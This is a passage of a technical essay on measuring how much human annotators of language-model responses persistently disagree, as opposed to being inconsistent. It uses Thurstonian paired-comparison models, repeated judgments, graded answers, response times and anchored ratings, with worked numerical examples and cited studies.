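Estimating an average over many questions takes far fewer judgments per question than estimating each question separately. The gap formula holds for each question, so it also holds for the average. A developer could take 1,000 pairs of responses and have one annotator judge each pair twice and another judge it once. The average τ would then have a standard error of about 0.04. This would show how much of the disagreement in a dataset lasts, but not which pairs it comes from.

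### Recovering the margin

Persistent disagreement in this sense is a variance of probabilities, and it depends on both the margin and how much tastes differ. Recovering the margin itself requires a model of latent values. *Two-level linear paired comparison models* (Tsai and Böckenholt, 2002) studies how individuals differ in paired comparisons, using a mixed-effects model in which each person departs from the population average. A simple normal version shows what repeated answers add.

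Suppose annotators' own margins between two responses follow a normal distribution. Its average is the margin, and its variance, b, measures lasting differences between people. Each answer also contains fresh normal noise with variance w. The pair dispersion is then √(b + w), and the vote share determines

z = margin / √(b + w).

When the same annotator answers twice, both answers share that annotator's own margin but have separate noise. The two latent differences therefore have correlation

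ρ = b / (b + w).

For a given vote share, the probability of answering the same way twice rises steadily with ρ, so the observed rate determines ρ. Simple algebra then gives

margin / √w = z / √(1 − ρ) and b / w = ρ / (1 − ρ).

Two repeats thus identify both the margin and the disagreement, measured in units of the noise.

When the vote is 50–50, the probability that an annotator repeats an answer has a short formula:

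P(same answer) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

If annotators have no lasting differences in taste, the chance that one gives the same answer twice is 50%. It rises to 67% when ρ, the share of variance due to lasting taste, is 0.5, and to 86% when ρ is 0.9. Even then, about one annotator in seven reverses, because many people's own margins are close to zero.

The same method separates B from C. Suppose each response has a momentary variance of 1 and the remaining 8 of C's variance reflects lasting differences in taste. In comparisons with A, w is 2 for both B and C, while b is 0 for B and 8 for C.

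| | B against A | C against A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 64% | 64% |
| Two different annotators agree | 54% | 54% |
| One annotator gives the same answer twice | 54% | 81% |
| ρ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lasting variance relative to noise, b / w | 0 | 4 |
| Margin in units of the noise | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The ratio of the two margins is 2.2, the true ratio. This design needs only two responses per prompt. If the noise is the same on every prompt, the design also provides a common unit across prompts, which comparisons within separate prompts cannot do.

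If the vote shares are known exactly and 100 annotators answer each question twice, the 95% range for C's margin over A runs from about 0.6 to 1.3 noise units. B's margin over A is no more than 0.44, so 100 repeats are just enough to show that C leads A by more than B does.

### Memory and unequal noise

These calculations assume that annotators don't remember their first answer. Suppose everyone answers at random, but 30% recall what they chose and choose it again. The rate of repeated answers rises from 50% to 65%, and the formula gives a ρ of 0.45. An analyst would then attribute nearly half of the variance to lasting taste when there is none. A longer delay between answers weakens memory, but it also gives opinions time to change, and the method counts a real change of mind as noise.

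The assumption that only fresh noise changes between sessions can be partly checked. Under the model, as many annotators should switch from A to B as from B to A, so a clear imbalance would mean that something else changed. The developer should also reverse the order of the responses for the repeat, because an annotator who tends to pick whichever response is on the left looks consistent if the order stays the same.

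The comparison of B with C also assumes equal noise across questions. If all of C's variance of 9 were momentary, annotators would repeat their answers about C only 54% of the time, the same as for B. The analyst would correctly find no lasting disagreement but would estimate a margin of 0.36 for both responses, although C's true margin is 2.2 times B's. Repeated answers can therefore distinguish a small margin from differences in taste, but not from high noise on a hard question.

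A third comparison can expose this error. With equal noise, the estimated margins are 0.36 for B over A, 0.44 for C over B and 0.80 for C over A, and the first two add up to the last. If C is simply hard to judge, the estimates are 0.36, 0.20 and 0.36, which do not add up. A developer who repeats all three comparisons can therefore detect unequal noise. Estimating it is harder, because three responses with unequal noise give three equations with four unknowns. Thurstone's Case III had the same difficulty with unequal dispersions.

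### One annotator, many pairs

Annotators find it tedious to answer the same question twice, and they may remember their first answer. A developer can instead ask the same person about different pairs that share a response. Thurstone's model needs a change before it can describe such data, because it rules out cyclic preferences if an annotator's latent values stay fixed from one pair to the next. Four responses form six pairs, which can be answered in 64 ways, but only 24 of these correspond to a ranking. The model gives the other 40 a probability of zero, so a single annotator with cyclic preferences would refute it.

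The remedy is the random error that the study of compact cars added to each comparison. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández credit it to Yoshio Takane, who proposed it in 1987. An annotator then chooses A over B when

value of A − value of B + error for this pair > 0.

The latent values now represent the annotator's taste, which carries over from pair to pair. The errors represent inconsistency and are independent of one another and of the values. Takane gave no empirical example and did not provide the constraints needed to identify the model, which later researchers worked out.

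Correlations between the same person's answers can separate taste from inconsistency. An error increases the variance of its own comparison but not its covariance with another. Suppose again that 8 of C's variance is lasting taste and all other variation changes from pair to pair. The comparisons of C with A and C with B each have a variance of 10 and share a covariance of 8, so their correlation is 0.8. About 51% of annotators would choose C both times and 29% would reject it both times. If C were only hard to judge, with no lasting differences in taste, the correlation would be zero and these shares would be 37% and 15%. C's vote shares in the two separate comparisons, 64% and 58%, are the same in both cases.

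Cycles, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, provide similar evidence. If three responses have equal averages and annotators answer purely at random, a quarter of annotators will produce a cycle. If taste accounts for half of the variance in each comparison, and tastes for each response vary independently and by the same amount, about 13% will. With an error variance of 0.29 and taste variances of 1, roughly the values Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt found for compact cars, about 3% will.

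Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt also used the car data to test whether noise was equal across pairs. A model that gave each of the 21 pairs its own error variance did not fit significantly better than a model with one variance for all of them (p = 0.85). This is mild support for assuming equal noise, but the cars were all similar products. A developer comparing a short joke with a 900-line program has less reason to make that assumption.

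When an annotator judges all the pairs in one session, a mood that lasts the whole session will be mistaken for lasting taste. Spreading the pairs over several days would help. The pairs also need to share responses. If an annotator judges only one pair from each of many prompts, a taste that affects only one prompt is indistinguishable from an error on that prompt. Only tastes that recur across prompts, such as a liking for long answers, produce correlations between the annotator's judgments, so such data tend to understate lasting disagreement.

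### What many pairs still cannot show

Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*, worked out which versions of the model are equivalent when each judge answers many pairs. The n + 2 constraints mentioned earlier come from this result. One sets the origin, one sets the unit, and the covariance shift requires one more for each response.

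In the celebrity data that Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández analyzed, each student judged all 15 pairs of the six celebrities. Anonymous votes would have supplied only 15 numbers, the share of students who preferred one celebrity to the other in each pair. Linking each student's answers added 105 correlations between answers. With a single error variance, the model had only 20 unknowns left to estimate after the eight constraints.

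The students' answers still fit a whole family of solutions equally well. If every variance is 1, any solution can be converted into another with a positive number c:

- multiply every average by √c,
- replace every correlation r with cr + 1 − c, and
- multiply every error variance by c.

The only limit is that the new correlations must form a valid correlation matrix. For the celebrities, c could be at most 1.10. That value gives the second of the two solutions described earlier, which has the stronger negative correlation between Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton. It also raises the error variance from 0.26 to 0.28.

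Taste and error variance grow in proportion in this family, so their ratio for each pair stays the same. The taste variance of the difference between two celebrities is 2(1 − r). In both solutions, it is 10 to 11 times the error variance for Reagan and Clinton, and about twice for Reagan and Barbara Bush. Asking the same students again would measure these ratios, b/w. The ratios imply that a student would repeat her choice between Reagan and Clinton about 88% of the time, but between Reagan and Barbara Bush only about 76% of the time.

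Both designs therefore show how much people disagree about a pair relative to their own inconsistency, but they show which response causes the disagreement only if the analyst also assumes independent tastes. With anonymous votes, a fixed noise term does not determine the unit, because an analyst can trade noise for dispersion without changing any vote share. Linked answers rule this out because the trade would change the correlations between an annotator's answers.

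The data requirements are manageable if the noise is simple. When Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández gave each pair its own error variance, two of the 15 estimates came out negative, which is impossible for a variance. Using a single error variance for all pairs solved the problem. They then used the fitted values to simulate 1,000 datasets, each with 96 students making a total of 1,440 choices, and the average estimates were within 0.02 of the true values. A different set of true values might require more data.

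### How consistent are annotators of language models?

Few studies measure how consistent annotators are when they give feedback on language models. The most direct recent measurement is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which annotators repeated 68% of their choices. If the even-split formula applies, this gives a ρ of 0.54, so nearly half of the variance would be momentary. The 95% range for ρ is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.8, even before accounting for the small number of annotators, which was ten.

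Each participant, however, judged answers to their own past queries, and one answer in each pair drew on their personal history. The variation in margins therefore comes from different questions as well as different people, so this ρ does not measure disagreement between people about the same responses. There is also no between-annotator rate to compare with the 68%.

The study dropped slight preferences from its main evaluation because participants repeated them less often than strong ones. But noise of the same size on every pair would produce the same pattern, because it reverses a small margin more often than a large one. The lower repeat rate is therefore no reason to think that participants judged the close pairs less carefully. Dropping those pairs also removes many of the near-ties that show how large the noise is.

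*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports much steadier annotators. They rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Agreement between annotators was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This suggests that people applied different but stable standards. But a one-point shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, and judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer.

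More studies report agreement between annotators than agreement between one annotator's repeated answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators rated 650 items under differently worded instructions, with at least three annotators per item, and their ratings matched 78% of the time on average. The study also cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered a chance-corrected measure of agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed the task was the same. Some apparent disagreement about responses may therefore be disagreement about instructions.

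Older figures for preferences are similar or lower. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual agreement rate in human preference data at 60–75%. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged 209 pairs and could answer "same". They agreed on 70% of the pairs and made opposite choices on only 4.5%. In most of the other cases, one group answered "same" and the other did not. A forced choice would have turned many of those "same" answers into random choices and made the two groups appear more opposed than they were.

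The theorem requires two rates for the same pairs: how often different annotators agree, and how often the same annotator agrees with themselves. None of these studies reports both for preferences between language-model responses. Their rates come from different people, tasks and answer scales, so subtracting one from the other does not reliably measure persistent disagreement. If different annotators agree 60–75% of the time and the same annotator agrees with themselves 68% of the time, the gap is between −7 and 8 percentage points, which is consistent with no persistent disagreement.

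*DMoERM* found that annotators agreed more on the overall winner when they first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic. Scoring the parts may have made each person more careful, or it may have led everyone to weigh the same qualities. The data leave both explanations open. Repeated judgments from the same annotators could distinguish them, since greater care would also make annotators agree more with themselves.

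There is also evidence against the normal model's assumption that inconsistency is harmless, evenly distributed noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the least consistent annotators from two sets of human ratings. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency only added random error centered on zero, and inconsistent annotators had the same tastes as everyone else, removing them would make the averages less precise but would not shift them systematically. The study found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, so a developer who estimates one noise variance for all annotators would misread part of that bias as a real margin between the responses.

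## What do ties, strength ratings and response times add?

Asking every question twice doubles the number of judgments. A developer can instead get more information from each judgment by letting annotators answer "no preference" or "slightly better", or by recording how long they take. These answers and response times indicate something about how large a difference the annotator felt, which a forced choice alone doesn't record. If annotators mean the same thing by "slightly" on every pair, a developer can compare pair dispersions with only two responses per prompt.

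### Cut-offs on the felt difference

The graded comparison model keeps Thurstone's latent values and adds a cut-off, t. On each occasion the annotator feels a difference between B and A, whose average is the margin m and whose standard deviation is the pair dispersion s. The annotator reports that B is better if the difference is above t, that A is better if it is below −t, and no preference if it lies in between. Cattelan traces the version with a normal curve to Glenn and David (1960) and the logistic version to Rao and Kupper (1967). The two shares are

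P(B better) = Φ((m − t) / s) and P(A better) = Φ((−m − t) / s).

Let z_B and z_A be the values at which Φ equals these shares. Then z_B = (m − t)/s and z_A = (−m − t)/s, so

m / s = (z_B − z_A) / 2 and t / s = −(z_B + z_A) / 2.

A forced choice gives only the first ratio. If t is the same for every pair, the second ratio is inversely proportional to the pair dispersion. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives m/t, the margin measured in cut-offs, a common unit even for pairs from different prompts.

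In the earlier example, B and C each win 64% of forced choices against A. Suppose annotators report a preference when the felt difference exceeds 0.5 and call the preferred option "much better" when it exceeds 2.

| Answer | B against A | C against A |
|---|---|---|
| B or C much better | 15% | 39% |
| B or C slightly better | 36% | 19% |
| No preference | 26% | 12% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 14% |
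| A much better | 4% | 16% |

C produces strong preferences in both directions and few ties. The ratio t/s is 0.35 for B and 0.16 for C, so C's pair dispersion with A is 2.2 times B's, as expected. With 100 annotators per pair, the gap between the tie rates of 26% and 12% is about two and a half standard errors. The method also works when the averages are equal and every forced vote splits 50–50, because wider dispersion still reduces ties.

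Three answer categories give two free shares, and estimating the two unknown ratios uses both, so none is left to test the model. Five categories give four free shares for three ratios, leaving one to check the normal curve and the symmetry of the cut-offs. Graded answers from anonymous annotators still cannot show whether C's dispersion is lasting or momentary. They also measure the dispersion of a pair, so attributing it to C rather than A again requires a third response and independent latent values.

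### London and Paris, Milan and Barcelona

The Vienna students who compared universities could say that they had no preference. The share who did so varied between comparisons, as two of the 15 show.

| Pair | First preferred | No preference | Second preferred | m / s | t / s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London–Paris | 186 | 26 | 91 | 0.41 | 0.117 |
| Milan–Barcelona | 104 | 67 | 132 | −0.12 | 0.283 |

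If both pairs have the same cut-off, the pair dispersion for London–Paris is 0.283 / 0.117 = 2.4 times that for Barcelona–Milan. The 95% range is about 1.6 to 3.7 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. London's lead over Paris is 3.4 times Barcelona's lead over Milan when each lead is measured in units of its pair dispersion, but about eight times when both are measured in cut-offs (3.5 and 0.4).

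Cattelan fitted a model with one cut-off and one dispersion for all pairs. Its estimates imply that 11% of students would have no preference between London and Paris and 12% between Milan and Barcelona. The observed figures were 9% and 22%. The gap for Milan and Barcelona is about five standard errors, so either the dispersions or the cut-offs differ between pairs.

The data also allow the earlier test of independence, in which the three ways of dividing four responses into two pairs must give the same total pair variance. For Milan, Barcelona, St. Gallen and Stockholm, in squared cut-offs, the totals are

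- 34 for Milan–Barcelona plus St. Gallen–Stockholm,
- 105 for Milan–St. Gallen plus Barcelona–Stockholm, and
- 119 for Milan–Stockholm plus St. Gallen–Barcelona.

The larger totals have standard errors of 30 to 40, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. If the cut-off is the same for every pair, students who liked Milan tended to like Barcelona too. The dispersion for that pair would then be small because a student's taste for southern cities affects their view of both, and students could still disagree widely about each city.

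### When the cut-off changes between pairs

Multiplying m, s and t by the same number leaves every share unchanged, so the shares can't show whether a pair has a wide cut-off or a small dispersion. If annotators applied a cut-off of 1.12 to C and 0.5 to B, B and C would have nearly the same three shares against A. If students needed a difference 2.4 times as large before choosing between Milan and Barcelona, the two pair dispersions in the table would be equal. Students might need that larger difference if they knew less about those universities and hesitated to choose.

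Differences between annotators are a smaller problem. If each annotator has a personal cut-off and the same mix of annotators judges every pair, the variation in cut-offs adds roughly the same amount to every pair variance. A standard deviation of 0.25 in the cut-off would barely change the ratio of 2.2 between C's and B's pair dispersions. But if different people judge different pairs, with cautious annotators on the political prompts and decisive ones on the technical prompts, the political responses will look less contested than they are. Assigning annotators to prompts at random removes this problem, but everyone may still be more cautious about politics.

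Cattelan describes several models that allow for uneven use of the scale. Some divide people into classes with different cut-offs, some let the cut-offs depend on a person's characteristics plus a random term, and others let them depend on the objects being compared. Models with object-dependent cut-offs cannot also give every pair its own dispersion, because changes in the cut-offs would offset changes in the dispersion.

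Margins offer a partial check on whether the cut-off is constant, because if it is, margins measured in cut-offs must add up across pairs. London's direct lead over Stockholm is 7.7, and the indirect routes through the other four universities give 6.5 to 8.7. This supports a constant cut-off only weakly, because margins on the equal-dispersion scale add up about as well, with a direct lead of 1.07 and indirect leads of 0.84 to 1.02.

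### When "no preference" means "I can't compare these"

The model also assumes that a tie means a small difference. But an annotator might choose "no preference" because a poem and a proof are good in ways that cannot be weighed against each other. Annotators may often give this answer on contested pairs, which would reverse the pattern the model relies on. If 15% of annotators find C and A incomparable and the rest answer as in the table, "no preference" rises from 12% to 25%, t/s rises from 0.16 to 0.34, and C's pair dispersion appears only 6% larger than B's.

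A result by Saravanan and colleagues shows what can be learned without the cut-off model. If annotators may abstain, their answers identify the share of judgments with no strict preference, α, and the net preference, g, whatever the curve. Abstentions do not identify the persistent disagreement, τ, but they do lower its upper limit to 1 − α − g². For London and Paris, α is 0.09 and g is 0.31, so τ can be anything from 0 to 0.82. For Milan and Barcelona, the range is 0 to 0.77. The data are therefore compatible with more persistent disagreement about Milan and Barcelona than about London and Paris, the opposite of what the pair dispersions suggest.

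Saravanan and colleagues deliberately put ties, refusals and incomparable responses into one category. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would help a developer keep incomparable pairs out of the estimate of t/s, provided annotators used the buttons as intended.

### The same problem in signal detection

Psychologists met this problem when they asked people to detect a faint tone in noise or to recognize words from a list. In signal detection theory, each item produces an internal impression, and a person says "yes" when it exceeds a cut-off. Suppose impressions of new words have average 0 and dispersion 1, and impressions of old words (those on the list) have average m and dispersion s. A yes/no test gives two numbers, the rates of "yes" to old and new words, which are too few to determine the three unknowns m, s and the cut-off.

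Suppose people say "yes" to 79% of old words and 50% of new ones. The cut-off must be 0, but m could be 0.8 with equal dispersions or 1 with a dispersion of 1.25 for old words. Suppose people also mark each "yes" as sure or unsure, and give a sure "yes" to 50% of old words and 16% of new ones. The stricter cut-off is then 1. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 lowers the normal score (the value at which Φ equals a share) by 1 for new words and by 0.8 for old words. The ratio, 0.8, is the dispersion for new words divided by the dispersion for old words, so s is 1.25. Because the same two cut-offs apply to both kinds of word, confidence ratings can be used to calculate a variance ratio that yes/no answers alone don't determine.

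Those cut-offs may fluctuate from trial to trial. If they vary with variance q, the ratio measured this way is √(1 + q) / √(s² + q), which moves towards 1 as q grows. For s = 1.5, a q of 1 raises it from 0.67 to 0.78, so the dispersions look more alike than they are. Ratings alone can't separate q from the item variances, because only the sums affect the answers. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee argued in 2009 that this noise is substantial in recognition memory. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann reanalyzed their data in 2012, ran a new experiment, and concluded that the noise is very small. Even if that is true for recognizing words, people have less practice judging whether a long answer is "slightly" better, so their cut-offs may be less steady.

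### Response time as an unspoken rating

People usually decide faster when the options differ more in value. In *Time Will Tell* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this regularity to recover preferences from noisy choices. They assume that the time taken for each choice decreases with the size of the difference felt on that occasion. The decreasing function can have any shape, but it must be the same whichever option wins.

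An analyst can then treat any answer slower than some deadline as "no preference", with the deadline setting the cut-off. Suppose an annotator who feels a difference of d takes 60/|d| seconds to answer. A two-minute deadline then corresponds to a cut-off of 0.5 on |d|, and 26% of answers about B against A miss it, compared with 12% for C against A. An analyst who did not know the formula could still compare the dispersions of the two pairs, as long as the formula and the normal curve held for both.

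Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make a weaker assumption than a normal curve. Votes alone do not show which option has the higher average utility without some assumption about the shape of the distribution. In one of their examples, people with varying attitudes to risk choose between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The sure payment wins 60% of choices, but the lottery has a slightly higher average utility because the people who prefer it prefer it strongly. By their first theorem, the average favors an option if, by every deadline, at least as many choices have gone to it as to the other. In this example, the fastest fifth of choices would all be for the lottery, but the sure payment leads in the end. The condition fails for both options, so an analyst using it would draw no conclusion, while one relying on the majority vote would wrongly conclude that the sure payment has the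 higher average.

Their second theorem concerns the margin itself. Suppose each felt difference is distributed symmetrically around its margin, with a dispersion that may differ between pairs. By symmetry, the probability that the difference exceeds twice the margin equals the probability that it falls below zero, which is the loser's share of the vote. If the winner's share is 64%, the fastest 36/64, or 56%, of the winner's votes come from differences larger than twice the margin. The time by which these votes have arrived therefore depends on the margin and not on the dispersion. Under the formula above, this time is 59 seconds for B against A and 27 seconds for C against A, so C must have the larger margin, although the vote shares are the same. An analyst who doesn't know the formula can learn the order of the margins but not their ratio.

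*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) generalizes this approach. If the analyst knew the function linking felt difference to response time, choices and times together would reveal the entire distribution of felt differences, including whether it has two peaks. An analyst who knows less about the function can recover fewer properties of the distribution. The paper mentions the polarization of political attitudes as one possible application. According to *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023), conclusions from graded survey answers depend strongly on the assumed latent distribution, and response times can test that assumption because they vary even among people who gave the same answer.

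These methods can use one answer from each person. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) adapts the first theorem to surveys and applies it to a representative UK sample. For almost 40% of the questions, the method contradicted a significant difference between groups in the raw answers. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that in several cases people gave the socially acceptable answer. The approach requires that one person's utility be comparable with another's, and that differences in response time mainly reflect strength of preference. The second requirement may fail if, for example, older respondents answer more slowly whatever their preferences.

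### Does a slow answer mean a small margin or a torn population?

A slow answer means that one annotator found the two responses close on that occasion. Most annotators will answer quickly if the margin is zero because half of them love one response and half hate it, but slowly if it is zero because everyone sees a tie. When the vote on a pair is even, fast answers are therefore a sign that annotators disagree strongly, while slow answers point to near-indifference.

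The drift-diffusion model, the standard account of decision times in psychology, makes this precise. Evidence accumulates as a random walk with average speed v, called the drift, until it reaches a boundary at b or −b. The drift is how much more the annotator values one response than the other. The average decision time is b tanh(bv)/v, or b² when v is zero. With b = 1.25, if every annotator has zero drift, the vote splits 50–50 and the average time is 1.56. If half have a drift of 2 and half a drift of −2, the vote still splits 50–50, but the average time is 0.62. In this second case, each annotator would also repeat their answer about 99% of the time.

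Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times identify the average drift even if each anonymous annotator answers only once. Their estimator weights each choice according to its response time, then averages the weighted choices. It estimates the boundary from the fastest answers. Its only assumption about the distribution of drifts is a limit on extreme values.

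Weighting individual answers matters when annotators differ. Suppose 60% of annotators have a drift of −0.5 and 40% have a drift of 2, for an average of 0.5. The second response gets 53% of the votes, and a Bradley–Terry fit with a known boundary estimates the drift as 0.05. For a single annotator type, dividing the average choice by the average time gives a number proportional to the drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) combines choices and times in this way to adapt a reward model to a new type of annotator, and assumes that several annotators share that type's rewards. For the mixed group above, the ratio gives a drift estimate of only 0.07.

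In principle, the model can be used to estimate more than the average drift. For an annotator with drift v, the probability density of choosing at time t is proportional to e^(±bv − v²t/2), where the sign depends on the choice. Only one distribution of drifts produces a given joint distribution of choices and times, so unlimited data would also determine how much annotators differ. Recovering the full distribution of drifts this way is numerically delicate, and Echenique and colleagues estimate only its average.

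They tested the estimator on 13,793 choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later payments, made by 98 people. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimator's cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998, where 1 means that the two sets of preferences point in the same direction. The choice-only estimate leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both estimates are close to the target, so heterogeneity did little harm here. The test compares only the direction of preferences, not their size.

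The result also depends on everyone using the same boundary. A careful annotator with a wide boundary is slower on every question, so fitting a model with one boundary for everyone would make that annotator's preferences look weaker than they are. Reading time is another problem, since an annotator may need two minutes to read a long answer and two seconds to reject it. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both.

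The two models of response time also differ in how they treat momentary inconsistency. In the model of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a large temporary fluctuation makes the difference between the options feel large, so the annotator answers quickly. In the drift-diffusion model, noise during the decision makes the annotator hesitate. Fast answers are therefore better evidence of lasting disagreement under the drift-diffusion model, though a developer would still want to repeat some questions to check that the disagreement lasts.

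### ResponseRank

Several methods use response times to train reward models without trying to estimate dispersion. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows why response times help even when all annotators agree. When one option is far better, nearly everyone chooses it, so the votes give little information about how much better it is. For linear rewards, the paper proves that the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes the growth polynomial.

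*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest, so it doesn't have to specify how response time depends on preference strength. It ranks them within groups whose response times should be comparable, such as comparisons by one annotator. Training then adjusts a single reward function so that faster choices tend to have larger reward gaps. An artificial entry with a gap of zero sits at the bottom of each ranking, which pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's. If a group has only one comparison, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

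In simulations with known rewards, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. It also recovered the relative sizes of the reward gaps better. Shuffling the response times removed much of the gain. The simulated annotators differed in speed but shared one reward function, so these tests did not include contested responses.

On real data, however, ranking by response time performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair from a pool of 227 annotators, and repeated each test with 30 random splits. They suggest that MultiPref's annotation form may explain the poor result, because annotators also had to rate strength, judge separate qualities and write justifications. Ranking by stated strength, "slight" or "clear", improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically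 significant (p = 0.41). Ranking by agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3 percentage points.

Agreement, the signal that worked best, cannot distinguish B from C, because both win 64% of votes against A and so count as equally weak preferences. Response times, if they worked, would rank C's comparisons with A as strong, because most annotators feel a large difference in one direction or the other. But a single reward function could not fit both the fast votes for C and the fast votes for A. The gain on RewardBench 2 shows that agreement helps a reward model pick better answers in general, but it is not evidence that the model learned the margins of contested pairs. ResponseRank also discards ties, which the graded comparison model relies on most.

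### Reward models trained on graded labels

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry loss to graded answers. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for "much better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is the one given earlier for a split vote, with this number in place of the vote share.

The method assumes that the average y equals σ(d), and in its experiments, finer grades and some tied pairs improved reward learning. The loss is linear in y, so only the average grade affects the fitted reward. With the five answers in the first table, the average is 0.59 for B and 0.63 for C, which gives reward leads over A of 0.38 and 0.52. C's lead is now larger than B's, whereas forced choices made them equal, but the ratio is 1.4 instead of 2.2 and depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. The average would also be 0.63 if half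 the annotators called C slightly better than A and half had no preference. The fitted reward would therefore be the same for a mildly better response as for one that 16% of annotators consider much worse than A.

Estimating dispersion from graded labels requires a different loss. The reward model would output both a margin and a dispersion for each pair, use the same cut-offs across the dataset, and learn from the probability of the exact grade each annotator gave. Khorasani and colleagues come closest to this by learning a noise scale for each prompt from strength ratings. But all pairs of responses to a prompt share that scale, so it cannot show that C is more contested than B.

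## Do absolute ratings settle the matter?

Graded comparisons share a common unit only if "slightly better" means the same amount on every pair, and even then they describe pairs rather than single responses. To learn about C itself, a developer can show annotators one response at a time and ask whether it meets a standard such as "usable" or "excellent". Each standard is an anchor, a fixed threshold on the scale of latent values. If all annotators apply the same thresholds, two anchors identify the average and dispersion of a response's latent values without any comparisons.

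### Two thresholds for two unknowns

Call the anchors τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ the lower. A response with average μ and dispersion σ passes an anchor when its latent value is at least as high, so the share of annotators who pass it at anchor k is

q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k) / σ).

Let z_k be the normal score of that share. Then μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ and gives

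σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Fang and colleagues prove this result for their reward model and present it as the remedy for the ambiguity of votes. The denominator can't be zero because fewer annotators pass a response at the higher anchor than at the lower one.

Suppose the anchors are −1 and +1. Annotators place response G above the lower anchor 84% of the time and above the upper anchor 16% of the time, so its normal scores are 0.99 and −0.99 and its dispersion is 2 / 1.99, or about 1. For response H, the percentages are 60% and 40%, so its normal scores are 0.25 and −0.25 and its dispersion is 3.9. Both responses average 0, so they tie when compared directly, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those comparisons gives them the same reward. But 40% of annotators place H below the lower anchor, compared with 16% for G.

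The same anchors separate A, B and C.

| Response | Below −1 | Between | Above +1 | Average | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 7% | 62% | 31% | 0.51 | 1 |
| C | 24% | 24% | 52% | 1.13 | 3 |

Anchors also resolve an ambiguity that rankings and repeated comparisons leave open. Earlier, dispersions of 1, 1 and 3 for A, B and C predicted the same votes as correlated values with dispersions of 3, 3 and 1. Under the first set, 68% of annotators place A between the anchors, but under the second only 26% do. Once the anchors supply the averages and dispersions, the vote between A and C provides an estimate of their covariance. The 64% share implies a pair variance of 10, which equals the sum of the two variances, 1 + 9, so the covariance is zero.

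With 100 annotators per response, the standard error of the dispersion is about 0.1 for G and 0.8 for H, which is easily small enough to tell them apart. The estimate for H is less precise because the anchors are too close together for such a contested response. Judgments are most informative about dispersion when the anchors lie about 1.5 dispersions on either side of the average. Each judgment carries only 18% as much information when the anchors are a quarter of a dispersion from the average, as they are for H, and 20% as much when they are three dispersions away. Fang and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which anchors that are too close give nearly redundant answers and extreme anchors give nearly unanimous ones.

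### Successive intervals

Psychologists had used this method for decades under the name of successive intervals. Judges sorted items into ordered categories from worst to best, and the analyst treated each boundary between categories as a threshold of unknown position. Adams and Messick (1957) set out the mathematics in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*. If one item's average and dispersion fix the origin and unit, the share of judgments in each category determines all the boundaries and every other item's average and dispersion. As with the confidence ratings of words, an item's dispersion is inversely proportional to the gap between the same two boundaries in its normal scores. The gap is 2 for A and 0.67 for C, so C's dispersion is three times A's. The two-anchor formula is the case with three categories, where assigning numbers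 to the two boundaries only sets the origin and unit.

Three rating categories are too few to test whether the distributions are normal, because n responses give 2n independent shares for 2n unknowns. Five categories give 4n shares for 2n + 2 unknowns, so two responses are enough for a test. The analyst plots one response's normal scores against the other's, with one point for each boundary between categories. If both distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the dispersions.

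This test was Adams and Messick's answer to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had called the use of normality to equalize units "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". An analyst can make any one distribution look normal by moving the boundaries, but usually can't do this for several items at once. Adams and Messick also showed that if each item's distribution can take any shape, every set of ratings fits and the data determine only the order of the boundaries. The choice between common bell-shaped curves matters less. A logistic curve would give G and H dispersions of 1.1 and 4.5 instead of the normal curve's 1.0 and 3.9.

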